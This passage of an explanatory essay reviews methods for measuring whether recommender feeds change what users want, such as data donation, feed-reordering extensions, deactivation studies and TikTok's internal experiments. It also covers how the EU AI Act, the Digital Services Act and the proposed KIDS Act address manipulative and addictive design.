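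In data donation, volunteers download their own records from platforms and share them with researchers. The records can cover years of use on several services, so they can help show whether someone pursues an interest outside the platform that recommended it. But volunteers may not be typical users, and researchers did not assign their feeds at random. If Finley's history fills up with jazz in March, the cause could be the feed or a new friend.

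A browser extension can rearrange a feed before the user sees it, so researchers can randomly assign different rankings without the platform's help. This works best on websites, although many people mostly use phone apps. The extension also generally has only the posts the platform sent. Because it can't retrain the recommender, it can test whether a different order affects people, but not what the system would have learned under a different reward.

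Deactivation studies pay people to leave a platform for a while. Kanwal and Tran cite one from before the 2018 US election, in which leaving Facebook reduced people's news consumption and political polarization and raised their reported well-being. Such a study involves a real withdrawal, but it removes friends' messages and events along with the recommendations. Stray and colleagues list the causal effects of recommenders among the field's open problems, partly because these effects are hard to separate from what users create, watch and share across several platforms.

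The records of companies' own experiments would often be the best evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. A group that size is much larger than needed to detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in the average. Such experiments can also put users at risk. One member of the control group was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the missing protection caused the death, but a company that already suspects a feed of causing harm needs a very good reason to leave anyone without the protection, and a rule for ending the experiment early.

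Martin reports that for the European Commission's investigation of the same feed, officials obtained internal documents and data, and analyzed around 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because they were concerned about repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" option stopped working after a while. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

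This is evidence about how easily users can stop, and it suggests that a regulator can test for that without access to a company's code. It doesn't show that TikTok's users came to want different things, or that the system had learned to change what they want. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from estimating how often the methods raise a false alarm.

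### What European law requires and allows

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is an effect of the system and not its objective.

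Franklin and colleagues criticized the 2023 draft for covering distorted behavior but not distorted preferences, and the final text still refers to behavior. They argue that a system could escape the ban by distorting someone's preferences now, even if the resulting behavior harms that person much later. The long gap makes it hard to identify the decision that went wrong. For example, if a feed spends months making Finley crave short clips, by the end Finley wants to stay up late each time it happens. Franklin and colleagues propose an explicit ban on systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

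Their diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy would be hard to apply. They define preferences broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that causes liking or disliking. A court would need some idea of what an undistorted preference is, and the tests of legitimate change give conflicting results in exactly the cases that would reach court. A narrower rule might require companies to run a policy comparison or a withdrawal study and hand over the results.

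The Digital Services Act (DSA) is more useful to auditors. Its strictest rules require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services each year, including risks to minors, and to take measures against them. Outside auditors examine their compliance. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the resulting documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and have built a searchable library of them. The audits check whether a company meets its legal duties, and this doesn't require anyone to observe users after recommendations stop.

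ChatGPT now falls under these rules. The Commission added it to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It listed ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

The DSA also gives auditors a possible baseline, since the largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. Under these guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, shouldn't nudge people towards the profiled one, and should stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled one is active. People who turn profiling off probably differ from those who don't,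 so an auditor would get a fairer comparison by inviting a random group to switch than by comparing people who chose each version themselves. The auditor would also need participants' consent to record what they watch or play.

Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest services to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks. This matters more now that other routes have closed. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut its CrowdTangle research tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). But Article 40 doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this gap by offering aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. Totals can't show whether a person who needed prompts in January was searching for jazz unprompted in June. Compliance has also been slow.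 The Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access only in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*).

The European Commission has begun to act against addictive design. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It judged TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because people can easily dismiss them (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*). In July it reached a preliminary finding about addictive design on Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*,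 2026).

The finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes" followed on November 6, and officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the officials want TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop relying on viewing time. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue.

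Relying on explicit requests would probably help people who can't stop watching what they would rather avoid, but it could also keep people from developing interests they don't yet know to ask for.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, would go further for children, but it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, its examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks and mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose benefits. Many streaks fit the second description. The proposal also covers AI companions and general chatbots, which regulators would supervise through the AI Act's system. *European Commission unveils EU KIDS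 Act* (LaCasse) reports that companies would have to show that their products are safe by design and submit new ones to an independent auditor. Checking a product for the features listed in Article 9 would not show the auditor what children had come to want.
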